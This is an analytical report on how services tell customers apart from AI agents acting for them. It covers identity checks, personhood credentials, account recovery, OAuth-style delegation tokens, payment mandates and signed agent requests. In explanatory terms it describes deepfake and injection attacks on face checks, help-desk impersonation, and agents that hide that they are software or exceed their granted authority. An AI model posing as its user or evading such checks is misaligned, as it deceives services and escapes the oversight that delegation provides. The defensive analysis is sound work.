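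The time limits were designed for people who walk away from their computers, leaving the session inactive until the idle limit ends it. NIST's rules let any activity restart the idle clock, so an agent that clicks something every ten minutes can keep a level 3 session open until the overall limit of 12 hours. The service doesn't require the key again until then.

An emerging standard for device-bound sessions ties each session to a key on the customer's machine. This makes a stolen cookie useless on another computer, and it would also block an agent that runs on a company's servers with a copy of the cookie. It would not stop an agent in the customer's own browser. An access token, which lets software act on the customer's behalf, doesn't show that the customer is present either, and NIST explicitly forbids services from inferring that it does.

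NIST does not regard this as a failure, because its levels address the theft of credentials, not their willing disclosure. It even expects some people to share devices. Several family members may receive their login codes on one phone, and NIST advises services to allow this, though they may cap the number of accounts per device to limit fraud. The person controlling a device can therefore be anyone in the household.

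A valid signature makes it much more likely that the claimant is either the principal or someone the principal has given access. Like a shared security answer, it does not help the service tell those two apart. The key keeps out impostors, which the security question could not do, but the service still has no record of what the principal allowed the agent to do.

A key also accepts a principal whom somebody else has deceived, such as the chairman of Fideuram.

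### Matching a face to a document

A key can only show that the same claimant has returned. When a customer opens an account, or has lost every key, the service needs another way to connect the claimant to a living person. Many services ask for a selfie and a photograph of an identity document. Software, sometimes with a human reviewer, checks that the document looks genuine and that the two faces match.

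Criminals can now make or buy both the selfie and the identity document. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warned in *Personhood credentials* that AI tools could create a realistic selfie of any person holding what looks like their driving licence. Criminals could also buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) profiled Yuriy Nazarenko, who created OnlyFake, a website that let anyone make realistic fake identity documents with AI.

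Genuine documents leak too, partly because the companies that check them keep copies. McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, reported that the leak would renew debate about whether companies should store raw images of documents.

A US service can pay to check the details on a driving licence against official records. This catches invented identities, but Adler and colleagues point out that the check did not include the photograph on record. A forger who combines a real person's details with a different photograph could pass it.

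Services also try to check that the face belongs to someone in front of the camera. Older NIST guidance, quoted by Adler and colleagues, let staff ask the applicant to turn their head or answer questions, to rule out a recorded video. Adler and colleagues argue that this no longer works well, because AI can animate a face in real time. They give examples showing that the attack is possible, but do not measure how often commercial checks fail.

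In a *presentation attack*, an attacker holds a fake, such as a printed photograph or a mask, up to the camera. In an *injection attack*, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds fake video straight into the software. For face matching at login, NIST requires services to check for presentation attacks and recommends that fewer than 7 per cent of them succeed in testing.

At that limit, and with the recommended ceiling of 5 per cent on wrongly rejected customers, a match multiplies the odds that the face is the customer's by 0.95 / 0.07, or about 14. Against an impostor who uses their own face, a match multiplied the odds by 9,500. Ten tries at 7 per cent each would give an attacker a 52 per cent chance of at least one success, if the tries were independent. The 7 per cent figure leaves out injection attacks, for which NIST mainly advises verifying that the images come from a trustworthy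 camera.

Live video calls have the same weakness. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) quotes an account by World, a company that sells a remedy, of a 2024 case at the engineering firm Arup. An employee transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake.

A face check usually lets the principal through. The authorised agent cannot pass honestly because it has no face, but the principal can take the selfie for it. A human impostor or an impostor's agent passes whenever the forged document and face are good enough.

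### Credentials that prove only personhood

Some services, such as online polls, only need to check that each visitor is a different person. Adler and colleagues propose *personhood credentials* for these services. Each is a digital certificate stating that the issuer believes the holder is a real person to whom it has not already issued one.

The design has to meet two requirements:

- **One per person.** Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and the credential expires or requires regular renewal, to reduce use by anyone other than the original holder.
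- **No tracking.** The holder has a different pseudonym at each website, so that neither the websites nor the issuer can connect the person's activities, even if they cooperate.

The holder uses a *zero-knowledge proof* to prove that the credential is valid without showing it. This is a mathematical method for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A poll could accept one vote per credential without learning any voter's name.

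The proposal relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. Enrolment therefore has to include a physical step, such as visiting an office or presenting a passport that required such a visit to obtain. An issuer that accepted a photograph of a passport would again be vulnerable to forged documents.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers of credentials, such as governments and private organisations, so that no single one can shut a person out or gather too much information. A person could then hold several credentials. If a website accepted five issuers and gave one account per credential, one person could open five accounts. They consider this acceptable because fraud at scale needs thousands of accounts.

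Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded World, the best-known scheme of this kind. The paper states that it endorses no particular system.

A personhood credential does little to help a bank decide who may access an account. The account holder, an impostor, and an AI agent acting for either of them could all pass, because an impostor is a person and can get a credential honestly, and an agent can present the credential of the person it acts for. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential does not confirm anyone's legal identity.

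A credential can still limit how often an impostor tries. If a bank let each credential claim no more than three accounts, an impostor whose software could call the bank about 1,000 customers' accounts would need 334 credentials. Today the impostor needs only the files. The bank could also bar a credential after a fraud, and its holder could not simply come back under a new name. Adler and colleagues suggest using the threat of being barred to hold people responsible for their AI agents, but they accept that some services will need to know exactly whom an agent represents.

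### Lent and sold credentials

When an issuer grants a credential, a person has enrolled for the first time. A service also wants to know that the same person is using the credential now, which is true only while that person keeps control of it.

If a holder lends the credential, the person who enrolled is real, but someone or something else is using it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a credential can open unlimited accounts. People would pass the check for a fee and hand each account to an AI, much as paid workers solve CAPTCHAs. A strict limit on accounts per credential makes this less profitable, because each lender has only a few to offer.

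Selling credentials does more damage, since one buyer can collect many of them. A buyer with 200 credentials looks like 200 different people to a website. The privacy rules make this buyer hard to catch, because the website cannot see who enrolled for each credential or compare records with other websites to find that the same 200 are always used together.

People have already sold such accounts. In August 2024, the Singapore Police Force (2024) announced that it had arrested four men and a woman suspected of involvement in buying and selling accounts with Worldcoin, as World was then called. Officers seized more than 200 mobile phones. By September the police were investigating seven people, according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). The police cited the offence of running a payment business without a licence,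 and warned account holders that they would be liable if a buyer misused their account.

An issuer can respond by periodically checking the holder's face again. That should catch a buyer whose face doesn't match, unless the buyer has a good enough fake. It will not catch a willing lender, who can take another selfie and return the phone to the borrower.

Replacing stolen credentials involves a similar trade-off. Letting holders easily cancel and replace a credential discourages theft, because a stolen one will soon stop working, but Adler and colleagues note that it also weakens the rule of one per person. Services that forbid AI agents also can't tell from the credential whether an AI has taken over an account after sign-up. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for clues such as activity at all hours of the day, but then the service is judging behaviour again.

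### World's iris scans

World enrols people with the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and eyes. According to the company's own description, given in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the iris images into a code, checks that the person has not enrolled before, sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. The scan happens once and the credential then stays on the phone, so in daily use it has the same limits as any other secret stored on a device.

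Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Biometric Update reported in June 2026 that 18 million people in 160 countries had enrolled with iris scans. No other scheme is nearly as large. Proof of Humanity, one of its older rivals, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

Regulators have objected mainly to how World recruited people, by giving them cryptocurrency in exchange for a scan. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court found in May 2025 that the payments had induced people to consent, and ordered the deletion of the data. The Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion that October. Hong Kong's regulator called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" in 2024. Thailand ordered the company to delete 1.2 million scans, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025).

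Paying people to enrol may also weaken the credential. Someone who enrols for the money and has no use for the credential loses little by selling it. The Singapore cases fit this explanation, though they do not show how many holders have sold.

Biometric Update has since reported that World's parent company, Tools for Humanity, planned to shrink in most of its markets and concentrate on enterprise security. In October 2026 the company released a version for Zoom. Torpey, citing a sales document, says the system compares the face the Orb recorded, a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's picture.

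After one check, the badge stays on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, or 30 days if the employer extends it. The badge can therefore be evidence of a match made a month earlier. Somebody else who uses the account during that time, or an AI with a convincing video of the holder, might appear with the badge.

World announced the Zoom product as part of a set of tools for financial firms. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the tools include verification of AI agents. No bank had publicly signed up by then. Two of the investment firms that helped develop the Zoom product, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's token, so their involvement is weak evidence of wider demand.

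Personhood credentials that depend on an official identity document would exclude the roughly 850 million people who have none. Adler and colleagues add that a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, and that people may stop speaking freely if they suspect that the system can identify them. ISACA gives proof of personhood its top rating for resistance to AI, which is hard to reconcile with the trade in accounts. It still advises organisations to consider the technology only in long-term planning, and notes that no major standards body has issued formal guidance on it.

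### Losing the key

People lose phones, break security keys and forget PINs. The service then has to let in somebody who can't pass the normal check, and an impostor can claim to be in the same position. NIST recognises four general ways to recover an account:

- **Saved codes.** The service gives the customer a long random code at enrolment, to print or write down and keep offline.
- **Sent codes.** The service sends a code of at least six digits to an address or phone number on file. A code by text message lasts ten minutes and one by email lasts 24 hours.
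- **Trusted contacts.** The service sends a code to a friend or relative whom the customer has named in advance, and that person passes it on.
- **Repeated identity checks.** The customer goes through the face and document check again, or the parts of it that the service needs to repeat.

None of these methods asks the customer to remember personal facts, which NIST bans as a way to verify identity, but each has a weakness. An agent or a burglar who has the printed code can use it. A code sent by text goes to whoever controls the phone number, and NIST restricts login codes sent over the telephone network because of the risks. An impostor may fool a trusted contact by cloning the customer's voice. A repeated face check is again vulnerable to deepfakes.

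To recover a level 2 account, NIST requires two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login device that still works, or a repeated identity check. It accepts the same evidence for most level 3 accounts, so a customer could use a printed code and a texted code to replace a hardware key that nobody can copy. A customer who originally proved their identity in person at the strictest level must instead match the biometric that the service recorded then.

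Suppose an impostor has a one in 100,000 chance of getting past the key and a one in ten chance of getting past account recovery. The impostor will choose recovery. If the principal gets in 95 per cent of the time by either route, the multiplier is 95,000 for the key alone but only 9.5 when recovery is also available. These figures are illustrative, but the weaker route will limit any real account in the same way.

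A service can make account recovery slow, which it can't do with everyday logins. NIST expects recovery to be rare and accepts long waits, and it requires the service to notify the customer every time. A customer who gets an unexpected notice during the wait has a chance to stop the impostor, so the delay helps no matter how much the impostor knows about the customer.

NIST also lets a service design its own method, such as a conversation with staff, if it analyses the risks first. In such a conversation, staff can easily go back to asking for personal facts. A caller who has lost a phone can't use it to prove their identity, and the employee wants to help. Asking for a date of birth or an employee number is quick, but an impostor's AI agent can have both ready.

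The 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, a casino and hotel company, followed this route. Attackers phoned the IT help desk posing as an employee, obtained a new login and used it to get into the company's systems, so they did not need to break the login technology. ISACA cites this breach and a 2025 attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer as evidence that people can undermine even sophisticated login systems. The damage can spread widely because such companies often use single sign-on, where one login opens many systems.

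ISACA now expects attackers to use cloned voices against help desks. It advises staff to call back on a number they have already verified or to confirm the request by another channel. An impostor with a perfect copy of the customer's voice and a complete file on the customer would fail the call back unless they also controlled that phone. If the customer had sent an agent to make the original call, they could confirm this during the call back. But the employee has to ask whether the customer sent an agent, because a customer who only confirms their name has not approved anything.

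Some call centres now check a caller's device before asking any questions. InTouch Credit Union, a US lender with more than 70,000 members, has moved from security questions to a check on the member's phone by a company called IDgo. According to the companies' own figures in *InTouch Credit Union boosts authentication with IDgo* (Salivio, 2026), IDgo's share of authenticated interactions rose from 2 to 24 per cent, and calls with staff became 60 to 90 seconds shorter, which freed about 250 staff hours a month across 10,000 calls.

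The 250 hours is what 10,000 calls would save at 90 seconds each, the top of the range. At 60 seconds, the saving would be 167 hours. If only 24 per cent of those calls used the new check, it would be between 40 and 60 hours. The companies gave no figures on fraud, or on how members without a working phone get through.

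## How a person can authorise an agent without lending it an identity

A customer who gives an agent a password, an unlocked phone or the answers to security questions has authorised it, but the agent uses the customer's credentials, so the bank's records show only the customer. This is *impersonation*. With *delegation*, the agent identifies itself as software, and the bank can look up who sent it and refuse anything the customer has not allowed.

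Letting an agent impersonate its user is easier than giving it separate authority. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on public comments about AI agents, reports that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry report in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations give agents their own identities and 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. When something goes wrong, the logs may not show whether a person or an agent did it.

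### Acting for somebody else in law

The law has long separated who a person is from whom they act for. Under a power of attorney, one person authorises another to act for them, either generally or for a single task such as selling a house. The attorney signs in their own name and states whom they represent. Some banks let a customer name a carer who can use the account, and give the carer a separate card or login. A company director can sign a contract that binds the company. A bank can check the identity and the authority of each of these people separately.

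The law of agency, which governs such relationships, also protects outsiders who cannot easily check an agent's permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes the doctrine of *apparent authority*, under which a principal can be responsible for an agent's unauthorised act if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission. A customer who lends an agent a password may run this risk, because a bank that receives the right password has some grounds to think the customer approved whatever followed. South and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how courts will apply these doctrines to software that acts autonomously.

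Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its online chatbot had told a customer, and lost, because the chatbot was part of its own systems. That ruling does not settle what happens when a customer's agent exceeds its instructions. Otsuka and colleagues found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot hold authority of its own or answer for misusing it. Any grant of authority has to start with a person or an organisation.

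US law on electronic contracts gives services a reason to check that grant. Under a uniform act that 49 states have adopted, two parties can agree on a security procedure for catching errors. If one party misses an error by skipping the procedure, the other may be able to avoid the error's consequences. South and colleagues see checking an agent's delegation as the digital equivalent of such a procedure.

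### Delegated access, step by step

Most people have already delegated access to software. A calendar app asks to read flight bookings from an airline's website, the airline shows a screen asking whether to allow this, and the customer taps yes. The standard behind these screens is called OAuth. The calendar app gets the bookings but never the airline password. An AI agent can take the calendar app's place:

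1. The agent, or the company that runs it, registers with the service and gets an identity and a key of its own.
2. When the agent needs access, it sends the principal to the service's own login page with a list of the permissions it wants.
3. The principal logs in there, for example with a passkey, so the agent never handles the credential.
4. The service shows the principal the agent's name and the requested permissions, and the principal accepts or refuses.
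5. The service gives the agent a single-use code. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, using its own key to prove that it is the agent the principal approved.
6. The agent sends the token with each request. The service checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that it covers the request, and then records what the agent did.
7. The principal can withdraw the permission, and the service stops accepting the agent's requests.

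The access token is a short-lived digital permit, often a small file that the issuer signs so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, South (2025) explains that a delegated token should contain two identities. The `sub` ("subject") field identifies the user who granted the authority, and the `act` ("actor") field identifies the agent that uses it. Some designs use `azp` ("authorised party") instead of `act`.

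| | Agent uses the principal's login | Agent uses a delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject on record | Principal | Principal |
| Actor on record | None | Agent |
| Permitted actions | Everything the principal can do | Only what the principal granted |
| End of access | When the session ends or the password changes | At a set time, or when the principal cancels |
| Log entry | "Customer changed the address" | "Agent changed the address for customer" |

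Traditional OAuth permissions are broad labels, such as for reading a calendar or making payments. According to NIST, concern about these labels led to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much finer detail. A service that supports it could let an agent pay one named supplier up to $200.

The agent's own identity also needs to be linked to someone accountable. The Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting AI models to outside tools, has let any program register itself automatically. South's OpenID paper warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or company. A bank that records "agent 48213" in the actor field learns little about who is responsible if anyone could have created that agent a minute earlier.

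Thieves can steal tokens too, and most tokens work for anyone who holds them. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a secret key that the agent holds. The agent has to sign each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that NIST's guidance on protecting tokens became final in September 2026 and covers how to issue, verify and revoke them.

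Cancelling a grant can take longer than the last step above implies. A service that looks up every request in its own records can stop an agent at once, but one that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a cancelled token until it expires. South's OpenID paper therefore suggests limiting the number of actions as well as the time. An agent with permission for three payments of up to $50 can spend at most $150, however late the cancellation arrives.

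Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a prototype website with time limits of this kind. The user asks a separate server for a temporary key and chooses how far to trust the agent that will use it. In their example, a high-trust agent can work for two hours after it first uses the key, and a low-trust agent for five minutes. To log in, the agent must combine the key with a random number the website has just generated. The website then rejects any request for data outside the user's settings. They built the prototype because they had found in an earlier study that shopping websites had no standard way to delegate a purchase to an agent.

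### A grant that the customer signs

In ordinary OAuth, the service holding the account, or a server it trusts, issues the token. South and colleagues propose a grant that the user signs personally and that many services could check. They build on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind buttons that let people log in to one website with an account from another. A login provider vouches for the user, and their design uses three tokens:

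- The *user ID token* identifies the person. The provider issues it, exactly as in an everyday login.
- The *agent ID token* identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent is able to do and where it falls short.
- The *delegation token* links the two. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other tokens, the limits on the agent, and an expiry time or an address where services can check for cancellation.

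The user logs in to the provider, registers the agent and signs the delegation token. Any service that trusts the provider can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. If someone copied the delegation token to a different agent, the references would no longer match.

A service can use the agent's description to work around the agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who sends a text-only agent into a patient portal. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and shows it everything, including a video assessment that it cannot watch. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the portal had received the agent's limitations in advance, it could have asked for a human to watch the video.

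Their design has drawbacks, which they acknowledge. The user may have to sign in separately for each service, much as when setting up a new email program. The login provider can also see which services the agent visits and build a profile of the user. Users could instead hold signed credentials themselves and show each service only the relevant part, as in the personhood proposals, but less software supports this than OpenID Connect.

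People tend to state an agent's limits in ordinary language, which is too imprecise for a service to enforce. South and colleagues suggest having a language model turn these instructions into formal rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. For example, a user might write that an agent may read and edit the folders for one project but must stay out of the financial ones, and the model would write rules listing the folders. Even if somebody hijacks the agent, it cannot open the financial folders. The weak point is the review, because a user may skim a long list of rules and miss a mistake.

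This method works well for limits on resources, such as which account an agent may use or how much it may spend. It is much less useful for a task such as "get me a good deal", because no rule can define in advance which deals are good.

### The bank call with a delegated agent

Suppose the customer in Porter's story, whose AI agent negotiated a debt with a bank, owes $5,000 and would accept a settlement of up to $3,000. With delegation, the customer logs in to the bank's app with a passkey, selects the agent and approves a grant:

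| Part of the grant | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The customer |
| Actor | The agent, and the company that runs it |
| Permitted | See the balance of this one debt and negotiate a settlement |
| Limit | $3,000 in total |
| Expires | After 24 hours |
| Before any deal takes effect | The customer confirms the terms on their own phone |

The agent contacts the bank online and presents its token. The bank's system checks the token and shows the employee that the other party is software acting for this customer, with permission to discuss this debt and nothing else. The employee has no reason to ask for a mother's maiden name. If the agent tries to change the customer's address, the system rejects the change because the permission doesn't cover addresses.

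The bank first asks for $3,400. The agent may argue, but the system will not record a deal above $3,000 even if the agent agrees to one. They settle on $2,800 in four payments of $700. The bank then asks the customer to confirm through Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends an approval request to a device the customer registered earlier. The customer doesn't need to be on the call or have a browser open. The phone shows the total, the instalments and the dates, and the customer approves them with a passkey or lets the request lapse.

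The approval has to apply to exactly those terms. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company ChainIT, proposes computing a short fingerprint of the whole transaction, including the payer, the payee and the amount. The customer's approval covers only that fingerprint. If an employee then typed $3,800 by mistake, the fingerprint would change and the approval would no longer apply.

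At the end, the bank has a record that the customer authorised an agent, the agent negotiated and the customer accepted the result, whereas Porter's bank had only a set of correct answers. A human impostor with a complete file on the customer cannot create the grant without getting past the passkey, and an impostor's agent has no token to show.

The grant is only as secure as the login behind it. An impostor who takes over the account through a weak recovery process can authorise an agent and then approve the final deal, so the second confirmation doesn't stop this attack. A bank that let customers set up a grant by answering security questions would still depend on those questions to keep impostors out.

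The example also weakens the customer's negotiating position. Because the bank enforces the $3,000 limit, it knows the most the customer will pay and has little reason to accept $2,800. The customer could leave the limit out of the bank's token and give it only to the agent. The final confirmation would still protect the customer from a bad deal. Another option is a cryptographic proof that the agreed sum is within the limit, without revealing the limit, though a bank that could test one sum after another would soon find it.

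### What the telephone lacks

Porter's agent phoned the bank, and a phone call has no built-in way to carry a token. OAuth sends tokens inside web requests, where software checks them. An agent could read one aloud, but it may be hundreds of characters long, and an employee can't verify a digital signature by ear. Many US phone companies now sign caller numbers to prevent faking, but the signature is evidence only of the caller's right to use the number, not of whom the caller represents.

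A bank could avoid this problem by keeping the grant in its own records. The customer would create the grant in the bank's app and receive a short reference number, which the agent would read out so the employee could look it up. Anyone who overheard the number could use it, but only for one day and one debt, and the customer would still have to confirm the deal. This would work for a single bank, but an agent that also calls the gas company, the insurer and the airline would need a different arrangement with each, and the customer would have to create a grant in every app first.

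Khoury and Cerda (2026), in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, list three questions for a service that receives such a call: whether the caller is a machine, whether it is a fraudster, and whether there is "a valid delegation from our actual customer or employee". They argue that NIST has so far addressed mainly the first two. They also warn that a customer's approval by voice or video can be faked. Pindrop sells software that detects synthetic voices, so it gains from this warning, but Hong and colleagues' experiments with cloned voices support the concern. A customer saying "yes, that's my agent" when an employee rings is weaker evidence than a passkey confirmation.

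Khoury and Cerda recommend storing the approval as a separate record, including how the customer proved their identity and any signs of a synthetic voice, and linking it to everything the agent does afterwards. That would help investigators, but the employee still needs a way to receive the delegation during the call.

People who use the telephone because they have no smartphone could authorise an agent in a branch or by post, as they would register a power of attorney. That takes days, which is too slow for a grant meant to last 24 hours.

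### Signed mandates for payments

A payment involves more parties than a negotiation with one bank. The shop, the card company and the customer's bank may each need evidence that the customer wanted to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides this evidence through *mandates*, signed digital records of the customer's instructions. South's OpenID paper describes two kinds of mandate.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy two concert tickets for Friday, for no more than $200, as soon as they go on sale. The customer signs this instruction as an *intent mandate*. When the agent finds tickets for $180, it shows them to the customer, who approves that exact purchase by signing a *cart mandate*. If the customer has approved the purchase in advance, the agent can create the cart mandate itself, but only if the tickets meet the conditions exactly. If the tickets are for the wrong day and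 there is a dispute, the parties can compare the two mandates to see whether the customer, the agent or the shop made the mistake.

Advance approval is more reliable when the instruction is exact. "Two tickets for Friday under $200" is easy to check, but "good seats at a fair price" leaves the decision to the agent. Spending limits can also fail when an agent does several things at once, because, as Blackburn and colleagues point out, two requests can read the same balance at the same moment. If an agent has $300 left, two of its tasks could each check that balance and then spend $200, for a total of $400. Blackburn and colleagues suggest reserving the money before approving each payment, so that only $100 is available to the second request.

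Card companies have their own schemes. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell them from anonymous bots, and they can also pass on what the customer intends to buy. The protocol builds on the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, a proposal that South's OpenID paper compares to a passport for agents. Web Bot Auth identifies the platform that runs the agent, so a shop still needs evidence of what the customer has authorised. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets agents pay with a stand-in for the customer's card details, but Kim and Kim note that it works only within Mastercard's own system.

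These schemes have to fit rules written for human payers. European Union law requires payment providers to check at least two factors for most electronic payments. For online payments, the check also has to cover the specific amount and payee, so a customer's approval of €40 to one shop does not authorise €400 to another.

An agent that fills a basket and leaves the customer to confirm it on a phone fits this rule well. The cart mandate serves much the same purpose as the existing confirmation. An agent that has the customer's password and can read their text messages could also pass the check, but that is impersonation, and the bank would wrongly believe the customer took part.

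The difficult case is an agent that buys alone under an earlier instruction, because the customer had no final amount or payee to approve when giving the instruction and is absent when the agent pays. The EU rules let providers skip the check for some small payments and for payees the customer has marked as trusted. A shop can also collect later payments, such as a subscription, under an agreement that the customer authenticated at the start. These exceptions suit an agent that reorders groceries from the usual shop, but they poorly suit one that picks a new shop by itself, unless the payment is small.

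Asking the customer to approve every action doesn't work well, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send a victim repeated login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. South's OpenID paper gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget and might make hundreds of changes in seconds. It suggests setting limits in advance and asking a person only about unusual or risky actions. In the bank example, the customer has to respond twice, to set up the grant and to accept the deal.

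### How far the standards have got

The basic parts needed to authorise an agent this way already exist. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that OAuth handles delegation well when one user authorises one agent to use one service. The table uses their April survey, South's OpenID paper and NIST's August post to show the state of the main parts in 2026.

| Part | Purpose | State |
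|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Limited access for one agent at one service | In wide use |
| SPIFFE | Short-lived identities for software inside an organisation | In use |
| Backchannel authentication | Approval on the customer's own device | Published standard |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Signed mandates for purchases | Published by Google |
| Web Bot Auth | Signed identity for agents on public websites | Proposal before an internet standards body, with support from Cloudflare and others |
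| AIMS | Combined identity and delegation for agents | Early draft with an unfinished security section |
| Three-token delegation | A grant that the user signs | Research proposal |
| Agent authenticators from the FIDO Alliance | Agent keys tied to a user's identity | Early work |
| Chains of several agents | Tracing authority back to the first user | No production-ready standard |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for an agent's identity and for chains of delegation, and is designed to work with existing OAuth systems. The chains matter when one agent delegates to another. If the customer's assistant passed the debt to a specialist negotiating agent, the bank would need to trace the specialist's authority back to the customer and check that it was no broader than the assistant's. Software can't yet check the breadth reliably because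 services don't share a vocabulary for comparing permissions.

NIST argues that identity systems for agents should build on established standards, and that most of the present trouble comes from old mistakes such as shared passwords and excessive permissions. Otsuka and colleagues instead want new infrastructure designed from first principles, because software can copy itself and may behave differently each time. Their strongest point is that a valid credential identifies an agent without showing what it will do next. This matters a great deal for long chains of agents that act unsupervised, but less in the bank example, where one agent deals with one bank, the limits are precise and the customer approves the result. In cases like that, the main obstacle is that banks and agent companies have not adopted the methods already available.

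NIST's project on the subject is still at the planning stage. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The centre asked for comments by 2 April on questions such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's. It proposed to build working examples in its laboratories from commercial products and publish a practical guide.

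The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November. That description still called the project "planned". Responses to a separate NIST request about the security of AI agents expressed similar views. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) found a consensus that the agency's *Digital Identity Guidelines* are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

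The centre has since released a summary of the comments, and its staff have published two blog posts. The second, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, appeared on 27 October. The centre has replaced the fixed deadline with a rolling process. In mid-November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", and the centre had not yet published a project description. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI.)

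When the project starts, it will not cover a customer's agent that contacts a bank. Booth and colleagues limited the initial work to agents inside organisations, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. They left agents from untrusted outside sources, and those acting for individuals, for possible later stages. In its August post, NIST acknowledges that the consumer case is harder, because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may not recognise it as software. NIST also says the secure method will have to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing their passwords. At present, a customer can give an agent a password in one message, but can make a proper grant only if the bank has built a way to receive it.

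## Agents that hide, are refused or exceed their authority

Delegation depends on the agent identifying itself as software and the service agreeing to deal with it. An agent whose maker expects a refusal may pose as the customer. Even an agent with genuine authorization can do something the customer never wanted.

### Signed web requests

Websites have long relied on automated visitors to identify themselves. Each request includes a user agent string, a short text that names the browser or bot, but a program can put any name there. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) describes the usual check: the website compares the visitor's network address with a list that the bot's operator publishes and must keep current. *Verify an AI Agent*, a practitioner's guide, warns that attackers can fake the network address too.

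Web Bot Auth replaces the agent's self-description with a signature. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys, publishes the public one in a directory and signs each request with the private one. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2025), a draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's technical standards body, requires the signature to cover the website's address and state which key made it, when it was made and when it expires. A thief who copied a signed request could not use it on another website or after the expiry time.

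Cloudflare applies the method to what it calls signed agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a signed agent as one that an end user generally directs, that follows Cloudflare's policy and whose platform signs its requests. Cloudflare lists these agents alongside the bots it has verified, so a website owner can set different rules for a customer's shopping agent and a company's crawler. The standard is unfinished, with three drafts in circulation at the end of August 2026, but *Verify an AI Agent* reports that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI already use it in production.

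A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever holds the platform's key. None of the required fields names the customer or states what the customer allowed. An impostor who subscribes to a commercial agent gets the same signature as an honest subscriber, although the service can ask the platform to close the impostor's account.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, objects that Cloudflare built its version for bots first and put itself in charge of deciding which agents get in. The signature method does not require Cloudflare to decide, because a website can fetch the public keys and check signatures itself. But a small website that leaves the checking to Cloudflare also accepts Cloudflare's policy on who counts as a signed agent.

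### Why an agent would stay silent

Signing is voluntary, and it can get an agent blocked. Of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, Cloudflare's free settings fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. A company that wants its agent to complete tasks could reasonably decide not to sign.

Comet, a browser with a built-in shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, does not appear to identify itself to websites. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, found no documented way in which it does. Its requests appear to come from the user's home internet address, and outside accounts report that it uses the same user agent string as Google's Chrome.

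Browsers misidentified themselves long before AI agents appeared. The blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, from Educated Guesswork, explains that websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise. The string Chrome uses to identify itself therefore includes names associated with Firefox and Safari, and the smaller browser Vivaldi mostly copies Chrome's string. So a false browser name is weak evidence of fraud. But even when no fraud is intended, a service that wants to know whether a person or an agent is shopping loses that information.

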